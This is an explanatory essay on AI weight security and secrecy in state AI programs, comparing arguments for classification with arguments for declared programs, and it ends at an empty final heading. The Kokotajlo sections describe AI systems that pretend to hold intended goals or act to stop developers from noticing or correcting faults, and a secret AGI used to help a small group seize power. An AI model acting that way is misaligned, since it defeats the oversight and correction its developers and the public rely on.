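# Keeping Model Weights Secret in a Publicly Declared State AI Program

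## What a state AI program could keep secret

A state-backed AI program is frontier AI development that a government runs, funds, directs or shields, including work inside private companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A state that backs such a model does not want a rival to steal it, but other states and its own citizens want to know that the program exists, who runs it and what it is for.

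Some argue that only classification, the legal restriction of information to people with security clearances, can prevent theft. Others argue that a state can declare a program openly and still protect the parts worth stealing. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "secret program" can describe quite different arrangements.

### Weights, methods and copies

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of fragments until the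 model gives the right continuation a high probability. This typically takes months and a great many specialized chips. But a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model.

A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Open-weight models are files that anyone may download, modify and run, as Rogin and Frankel explain in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Once someone runs their own copy, the developer no longer has those controls. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, according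 to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one open Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could modify and run them just as freely.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. They include the mix of training data, changes to a model's design, the procedure for rewarding good answers late in training, and the record of failed experiments. Paying customers see none of this, and even an open-weight release leaves most of it out, because the weights are the result of training and contain little information about how to train a better model. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. An operator can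 monitor the network links that terabytes of weights would have to cross, but a method may fit in a paragraph, and the engineers who know it leave work every day. A thief can use a stolen method in every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights lose value when the next model comes out.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in. The copier sends many questions to a "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student is only a partial copy, whereas a thief who stole the teacher's weights would have the whole model, including any censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models and so has an interest in the result. CTGT trained a student on the outputs of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.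 When researchers asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student said evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models for distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress rests on distillation, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Distillation requires querying the model, directly or through someone else's account, so a state that kept its best model in-house would largely protect it from being copied this way, but would also give up outside customers.

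The further a rival trails the best closed models, the more it has to gain from stealing their weights. Rogin and Frankel report that in July 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was three points behind the best closed American model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about a dozen benchmarks. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, a gap of 18 points. The index changed its method in between, so the two gaps don't establish a trend.

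### Five layers

More than a program's weights and methods can be kept secret. The possible secrets can be sorted into five layers, from the outside in.

1. **Existence and sponsor.** Outsiders may not know that a program exists, or that a government stands behind it. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership, followed 18 government bodies to a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. None of them appears on the direct share register; each holds its stake through a fund or partnership. That does not show an intent to hide, and WireScreen worked from registrations and exchange filings, but someone who read only the register would miss the state.

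2. **Scale and place.** This layer covers the number of chips, the power they draw and where they stand. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centers elsewhere in Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese entities. An observer who counted only the buildings inside China would get the total wrong.

3. **Capabilities and uses.** Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release in spring 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and said so publicly. A state that trained an equivalent could keep quiet about the ability and put it to work.

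4. **Methods.** Western developers now obscure their models' chains of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A competitor who could read that text would learn something of how the model reasons and would have good material for distillation.

5. **Weights and security arrangements.** Here belong the file itself and the knowledge of how its owner guards it: which machines store it, who holds the keys, what would set off an alarm. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all keep the weights of their leading models to themselves.

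"Secret program" can mean one that hides the items at the top of this list or only those at the bottom. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret in the full sense, because the public did not know it existed until August 1945. A closed AI company is secret in a much weaker sense. The public knows that it exists and roughly what it makes, but outsiders may not have the weights or the recipe. American defense officials similarly distinguish between acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. The House committees' own report contains a small example of the weaker kind of secrecy. Its public table of contents lists a classified annex, so readers can learn that the annex exists but not what is in it.

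Much of the dispute comes from this ambiguity. "Only secrecy can stop theft" is close to a truism if it means that a developer must not hand out its weights, but it is a strong claim that needs evidence if it means that the state must deny having a program at all. The call to ban secret programs is similarly ambiguous. A ban would weaken security only slightly if it required a government to admit what it sponsors, but a great deal if it required the government to publish the assets. People who agree about both ends of the list can still disagree about the middle, such as figures for computing power or test results, because publishing these informs rivals as well as the public.

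The layers also depend on one another. A very large data center is hard to hide, so a large enough program may reveal its location and then its existence. Selling access to a model reveals much of what the model can do. A government that wants to hide the outermost layer therefore has to hide much of what is beneath it too, while a government that only wants to protect the weights does not.

### Classification and the non-secrecy pledge

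A government can classify its secrets, in addition to protecting them with contracts, locks and trade-secret law as a company does. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, defines three levels according to the harm that a leak could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see classified material, a person must have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that the person can be trusted. A compartment further limits access to a list of named people. Someone who leaks classified material can lose their clearance and job, and may go to prison.

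The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A private company's weights do not become classified merely because they are dangerous. The state would first have to fund the work, take it over or otherwise bring it under its control, which is one reason why people who argue for classification also tend to argue for a larger government role.

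Other states have equivalents. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose latest revision took effect in May 2024, also sets three levels of secrecy, based on how much harm disclosure would cause. It adds a looser category of "work secrets" for material that is not a state secret but whose release would cause trouble for the agency that holds it.

A non-secrecy pledge, a state's public promise not to develop advanced AI in a program whose existence it hides, would leave such laws in force. A state that made the pledge would have to declare its program by publicly admitting the program's existence, sponsor and purpose, but it could still classify the weights. The wording of the pledge would have to address the harder question of how much the state could withhold of the middle layers, between those basic facts and the weights, before the declaration became empty.

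### State backing at the end of 2026

In the United States, the most visible program is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. After one year, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners had committed another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed capping funding for mission-related work at about $468 million.

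The mission has been compared to the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits its ambition better than its level of secrecy, since its director discusses his budget in interviews. The mission is also a doubtful example of a state developing frontier AI, because companies contribute access to models they have already built and presumably keep the frontier weights.

The federal government has only loose control over those companies. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On September 29 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They agreed to internal controls, an internal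 team to check them, an outside auditor and an oversight committee of the board. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Its commitments apply to the companies and do not include telling the public what the government is building.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its announced task is to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies and the public, which does not include building models. Public documents cannot establish whether classified development is also under way.

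The fullest recent account of China's program comes from an adversary. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), released by the House Select Committee on China, is a joint report by two committees whose Republican chairmen want Chinese models out of federal systems. In their foreword, posted on the House Homeland Security Committee's site, the chairmen write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They see a plan to make the world dependent on Chinese technology.

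Chinese state media openly report the state's investment in AI startups. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes state-backed investors "piling into" the top startups and presents the trend as a national move toward technological self-sufficiency. Moonshot's new shareholders included a Beijing city AI fund and, according to Yicai Global (2026), the state-owned operator China Mobile. So the two sides agree that the state has invested but disagree about why. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, government support has played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models but is not the only cause.

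This backing has so far coincided with the publication of weights. President Xi Jinping endorsed that practice in general terms in July 2026, when he called for open source and sharing. That could change. The House report mentions others' reporting that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the two governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according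 to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

As quoted, these commitments provide for talks and warnings, but neither government promises not to run a hidden program. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A warning about an accident reveals something about what a model can do, and a state that denies having a program would have to admit to it before it could send a warning.

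## The case for classifying the program

The best-known argument for classifying frontier AI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over what it saw as a leak of sensitive information. He says he had only asked outside experts for comments on a safety document. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series, and launched a fund that invests in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He stands to profit if others come to believe that AGI is near, which is a reason for caution about his predicted dates for AGI, but less so about his reasoning on theft.

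### From a copied file to a guarded site

Aschenbrenner begins by describing a finished model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A rival who copies the file gets the benefit of all the money and research that went into it. He asks the reader to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Stolen bomb plans would have been worth less, because the thief would still have had to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

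A single theft could therefore wipe out a lead of years. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research on its own, just before its American developers set it to work on building better models. A country that had been far behind could use the stolen copy to start what he called an "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress that might follow. He did not claim that stealing the models of 2024 would have this effect, and thought that stealing OpenAI's GPT-4 would do little for China.

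The lead matters to him partly for military reasons and partly because it would give a cautious developer time. A developer with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months in the middle of the explosion on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, but a developer with a lead of one or two months would have to race. A theft that shortened the lead could therefore do great harm even if the thief never overtook the victim.

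Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, go further in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its laboratories. Until then, they argue, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued from the history of the atomic bomb that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejected plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. If he is right, classification would gain less time than Aschenbrenner hopes, though it might still gain some.

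Aschenbrenner next argues that private companies cannot stop a determined state. He notes that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft, and that Google DeepMind rated its own security at 0 in 2024, on a scale where the top level, 4, gave some chance against the most capable states. He relies most heavily on an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a private crash program, China could probably still take the weights if it made them its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to "the single digits". Aschenbrenner gives no method for the estimate and no figure for the private case, so it is best read as one informed person's judgment.

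Companies also have weak incentives to secure their models. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may lose to a competitor that does not. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

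Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they learned from quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks the government becomes indispensable when a foreign state commits billions of dollars, thousands of staff and perhaps special forces to stealing the companies' secrets. His case for a government project therefore depends on a forecast of how hard China will try.

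He argues that only the state has the powers needed to defend against an attacker of that kind. It can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on the experience of the National Security Agency (NSA). A company can fire or sue an employee who leaks, and prosecutors can already charge someone who steals trade secrets, but an engineer who talks too freely at a party risks much less than an official with a security clearance would.

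His list of what "state-actor proof" security would require includes:

- data centers with no connection to outside networks and with guards on the scale of a secure military base, both for training models and for running them afterwards;
- close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain, and new ways to keep data encrypted while chips work on it;
- researchers who work inside a SCIF, a sealed and guarded facility for handling the most sensitive classified material;
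- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave";
- rigid separation of information between teams, and sign-off by several people before anyone runs code;
- continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

The program must also guard the machines that run the finished model, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Aschenbrenner expects these to outnumber the machines that train it, and each group of them needs a copy of the weights. Guarding one laboratory in the desert would not be enough if the government or its contractors used the model widely.

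### Methods need protection first

Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets need AGI-level security years before weights do. An AGI's weights can't leak until someone has trained it, but in 2024 researchers were already working on the methods that would go into it. Securing the weights later would not undo an earlier leak of those methods.

He estimates that these secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He bases this on his reading of past progress, in which better methods improved efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a developer could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power needed the year before. Two years of such progress multiply to a factor of 10, and four years to a factor of 100. He also estimates that American export controls on chips perhaps triple Chinese costs, an effect that a single year's worth of leaked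 methods would cancel.

The calculation holds only if the rival would not have found the methods without stealing them. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. He thought China might get stuck once developers ran out of good training text, unless it obtained the new American techniques. But in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1, then the best OpenAI model available to users, on many benchmarks. Harris and Harris believe that China has penetrated the American laboratories, but they still regard DeepSeek's models as clear evidence of significant independent progress.

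Aschenbrenner thinks the methods can be protected. Thousands of people at the laboratories had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but he guesses that only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. Those people could be vetted and watched closely.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who measured how graphite absorbs neutrons in 1940 and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A German physicist made the same measurement badly and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. With no published figure to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed it. The example supports keeping methods secret, but it gives less support to classification, because Fermi withheld the result under pressure from a colleague, Leo Szilard, and no secrecy law required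 him to.

### The cost in speed

One objection is that these measures would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replies that the country would be better off working at 90% speed and keeping its lead over China than losing the whole lead to leaks. He adds that security will have to be tightened eventually, and that starting gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is close.

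The first reply compares perfect protection with total theft, but most real choices lie between the two. Suppose a country's advantage is its research speed multiplied by the share of its work it keeps from rivals. If it already keeps 70%, and new rules would raise that to 80%, the rules increase its advantage only if they slow research by less than 12.5%. Aschenbrenner's reply is strongest if the laboratories leak as much as he says.

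Others think American companies would stay ahead by moving faster, even if their weights or methods leaked. Aschenbrenner answers that China might build data centers faster than the United States and take fewer precautions, so it could win with models that were only as good as American ones. Even a narrow American win would leave little time for safety, and Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same weights.

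### The government project, forecast and fact

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that "security alone is sufficient" to make a government AGI program necessary. He also does not want a company's chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he doubts that commercial rivals would slow down for safety. But he says his main claim is a prediction that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily," Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He does not expect outright nationalization, and suggests that the companies might relate to the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

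In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reports that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts he checked had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not, and in some cases events had gone the other way. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars forecast, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

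The government has become more involved since then, mostly as a coordinator and protector of private companies. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to guard American AI against foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force addresses the risk that worries Aschenbrenner most, but the department said that "American innovators" would continue to power development. The White House group under Jay Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. A report early in 2027 could still recommend something closer to Aschenbrenner's project.

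He also predicted that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the public record is not enough to determine whether he was right. Copying a method does not remove it from the laboratory, so the theft may go unnoticed. When a rival catches up, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it copied the method or developed it independently.

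A state might also classify the research without taking over the companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a scheme based on the Atomic Energy Act, under which certain agencies could classify sensitive AI research even if the government had no part in it. Nuclear weapons information in the United States is "born secret", or restricted from the moment someone produces it. Applying that rule to AI would classify private companies' work, but the scheme would have to survive constitutional challenge.

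### A national effort to reach SL5

Later proposals keep much of Aschenbrenner's security program but ask for less secrecy. An Institute for Progress paper by researchers who co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights proposes a national "sprint" over two to three years toward SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The government would fund better hardware protection, develop ways to screen staff, and stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems using the techniques of real intelligence services. It would first build small pilot data centers that only run models, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

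The proposal aims for "optionality", meaning that the country would develop the means to reach SL5 quickly without having to apply them all at once. This is meant to avoid the loss of speed that Aschenbrenner's critics fear. The proposal does not require the government to conceal the effort.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a similar goal. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. She agrees with Aschenbrenner that companies cannot reach that level without the government, but doubts that they can adopt the government's usual methods as they are. In her view, security clearances take too long, the strict separation of information in secret programs would reduce productivity too much, and top engineers do not want to move to the desert. Many of them are also foreign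 citizens whom the laboratories cannot easily replace.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also describes the difficulty of staffing a secure program. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, and a standard government background check can take months or years. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris suggest using private background checks, which they think could be faster and better.

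The Manhattan Project faced a milder version of this problem and sometimes put speed first. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos despite a counterintelligence officer's warning about Oppenheimer's Communist ties. Groves did so because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. An AI program with strict clearance rules would probably need similar exceptions, and each one would weaken the protection the rules provide.

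Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that critics overstate what SL5 demands. Most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. Nevo thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5 only if it is critical to protect the system from a state's top-priority operations. The magazine corrected its article, which had reported him as saying any such project would need it. Limiting the harshest rules to small groups reduces the burden on staff, but it protects weights better than methods, because many more researchers need to know the methods.

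Nevo was less reassuring about models in use, saying there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract sensitive information from it, possibly including the weights. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Classification would help mainly by keeping the model in-house, which would mean giving up its outside customers.

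### What the secrecy is for

Aschenbrenner's list includes guarded buildings, vetted people and protected files. Nothing in it, or in his chapter on the project, requires the government to deny that they exist. In a footnote he recalls that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and writes, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also wants to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects, which the United States could hardly do while denying that it had a program.

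He does not say that a new pact among democracies should be secret. His model for one, the Quebec Agreement, was a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb, but he cites it for the pooling of resources and the promise of mutual consent before use. On his account, then, the government could declare the project and still classify most of what happened inside it.

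Those who run such a program may want more secrecy than that, for reasons that have little to do with theft. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would hide their progress for fear that the public would object, competitors would race harder, and opponents might shut them down. The essay cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. The AI Futures Project is a research group that opposes secret development, so this is a critic's account of other people's motives. Aschenbrenner does not defend secrecy on any of these grounds.

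One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to ask whether the secret would still be useful if nobody could steal anything. There would be little need to hide where the weights are stored or how the alarms work, but a program's leaders could still want to hide the program from voters or legislators who might stop it. The fear of provoking a rival is harder to categorize. It concerns national security, but the secret protects the country's head start, and a rival might speed up after a public announcement without stealing anything.

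In the United States, Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. In practice, the same restriction can both protect security and hide misconduct or embarrassing facts. Harris and Harris warn that public records requests could expose sensitive details of a data center, which is a genuine security concern. But an agency that refused all such requests would also keep citizens from learning what it was building. People without access to the files would find it hard to tell whether the agency had refused to protect security or to avoid scrutiny.

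### The unknown target

Another argument for hiding the program itself is security. An intelligence service has to know a target exists before it can recruit the target's staff, tamper with its equipment or sabotage its power supply. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the leaders of the American atomic program hoped that keeping Germany unaware of their work would make it less likely to spy on the work, sabotage it or speed up its own program, and that the finished weapon would come as a surprise.

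This led to strict rules about apparently harmless information. Groves explains in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), that the project allowed no publication that might draw attention to any phase of it, even if it disclosed nothing vital. He knew that intelligence services learn a great deal by piecing together published fragments. A job advertisement or an unusual equipment order could be enough to show them where to look.

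Aschenbrenner's reasoning could strengthen the argument, although he does not use it this way himself. In 2024 he thought that American security only had to stay ahead of China's current effort, and that China was not yet trying its hardest because it did not fully believe in AGI. An announced national project might convince it. Guards and encryption make each attempt at theft less likely to succeed, while concealment could lead a rival to make fewer attempts or put fewer people and less money into them. A state that could do both would be safer than one that relied on guards and encryption alone.

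The atomic program's leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the work, so concealment could only gain them time. Harris and Harris doubt that it would do even that for a large AI program. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that the United States could not hide such a project's energy use from its adversaries. Harris and Harris advise planners to assume that China will know about the project from the start.

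## The case for declaring the program and guarding its assets

Harris and Harris expect that a rival would detect a large AI program even if the state denied it. If they are right, a state gains little from denial and has to rely on protecting the program's contents, such as model weights. Supporters of a declared program base their case on this point, treating the program's existence and its contents as separate secrets, of which only the contents would benefit a thief.

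A rival that knows about a government's new frontier model still has to steal the weights by breaking into a network, recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment. Encryption, access lists and background checks hinder such theft equally well whether or not the government has announced the program, so a supporter of a declared program could adopt Aschenbrenner's whole list of measures.

A declared program can also withhold details that would help a thief choose a target, such as the names of the people who hold the encryption keys. Its supporters disagree about how much else to withhold, especially about algorithmic secrets. Under a moderate version of the proposal, the program would guard the weights and most of the methods but show outsiders what the models can do and why their developers think they are safe. Under a more radical version, it would publish nearly all of the research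 and guard little beyond the weights.

### Why Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, argued for the moderate version in the project's 2025 essay on training AGI in secret. He had once preferred secrecy because he expected openness to set off an intense race, and the winner to be a developer who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power.

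He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He thinks only international coordination could slow it down significantly. He also expects the Chinese leadership to find out what an American project is doing even if the American public does not. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, denying that a program exists mainly deceives the public, including the voters who pay for it, rather than rival governments.

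This argument is more convincing for a program's existence than for its progress. A foreign service might know about a data center and its power supply but not about the latest model's abilities, which it would learn from published test results. Kokotajlo replies that such disclosures would mostly give the Chinese government information that it would get by spying anyway or that would not help it race. That is probably true of a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may not be true of test results, because a rival that saw a large jump in a published score would learn that some new method works and is worth looking for.

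Kokotajlo also says he used to think about openness too simplistically. He now sees room for a compromise between publishing the weights and code and telling almost nobody anything. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticize the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the latest models and look for mistakes in the safety case, but terrorists would not have the weights. He does not ask developers to publish their code or training recipes, so most methods would stay guarded.

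His last reason is the risk that people will abuse their power. He used to think the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position. A small group in control of a secret AGI could instruct it to help them take over the government. Less drastically, they might ask it how to avoid standing trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

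A reader commenting on a copy of the AI Futures Project essay denies that publicity would solve this problem. The reader argues that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals will hold power, and that no existing procedure would let humanity as a whole make that choice. The reader adds that if the developers tried to set one up in public, the government would take it over or the result would be more or less random. Kokotajlo makes the more modest claim that a seizure of power becomes less likely when the rest of society knows what is happening. A legislature that knows about a program can hold hearings or refuse to fund it, even if nobody has worked out how humanity should choose an AI's goals.

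### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo's other main argument is about mistakes. He guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a frontier ability about three to nine months after developing it. He expects the gap to grow with AGI, partly because a project needs fewer people when the system can do research on its own. During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

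They would face decisions that nobody has much experience making. They might have to choose whether a system should always obey its official instructions, or refuse if the people giving them had become corrupt. They might learn of a way to redesign the system so that people could monitor its reasoning, but doing so would sacrifice a lot of time and performance. They would also have to judge whether a well-behaved system had the goals its developers intended or was only pretending to.

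That last possibility is why he thinks a small group is so dangerous. Engineers usually find faults because something visibly goes wrong, and then fix them. Kokotajlo expects hurried AI development to produce at least a few faults of another kind, in which the system acts to prevent its developers from noticing or correcting the problem. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single undetected fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a superhuman system that the people in charge wrongly believe to be safe. He describes the probabilities he gives to the different kinds of fault as guesses, but the argument for wider scrutiny depends only on the weaker premise that a few dozen busy people with a stake in the project could overlook a serious fault.

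### Promises and reporting duties

Kokotajlo proposes that companies make voluntary commitments and that governments back them with regulations or executive orders. He is less sure of the details than of the general argument. His suggestions are:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it even if it turned out to be possible.
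- Once a developer's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results for every ability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to all the models still in use inside the company.
- The developer would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment. Its own employees could criticize the document in public without asking permission.

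Kokotajlo thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety evidence. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions and that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks project leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the second drawback.

Several of the measures would make the program's assets harder to guard. Researchers who can query a model can also collect its answers for distillation. Monitoring can catch someone who asks millions of questions from one account, but it is less effective against a group that spreads them across many. Employees who criticize a safety case without prior approval might accidentally reveal a training method. A program that adopted the proposal would probably have to restrict the most sensitive abilities to a smaller group of testers and set rules on which technical details employees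 could mention.

The duty to publish results also depends on a trigger that outsiders cannot see. A developer could delay publication by postponing the test or running it under conditions that lowered the score. Someone outside the chain of command would have to check when the model crossed the threshold.

### Visibility between rival states

Kokotajlo mainly wants citizens and scientists at home to be able to see into a program. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also combine guarded weights with visibility, but they focus on what rival governments can see. They want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and they recommend that great powers be transparent with each other about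 data centers.

The recommendation to declare the program and guard its assets comes from a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this theory, a state that seems close to dominating the world with AI, or to losing control of its AI, threatens its rivals' survival, so they can be expected to sabotage its project. They could corrupt its training data, hack its cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. If every state knows this, none should dare to attempt such a project.

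A rival that cannot distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots might attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it obeys the agreed limits, though they call this speculative. If the theory is right, a state endangers itself by hiding its program, because a rival that discovers it is likely to assume the worst.

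In this strategy, guarding weights partly conflicts with visibility. Deterrence works only if rivals can interfere with each other's projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues include stealing weights among the covert steps a state might take against a threatening project. Security strong enough to stop a great power's spies would also stop some of its saboteurs. A state with such security would look more threatening and would need to offer more inspection to reassure its rivals. The paper relies on nuclear history and strategic reasoning because no state has yet tested the arrangement with AI.

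### Publishing almost everything except the weights

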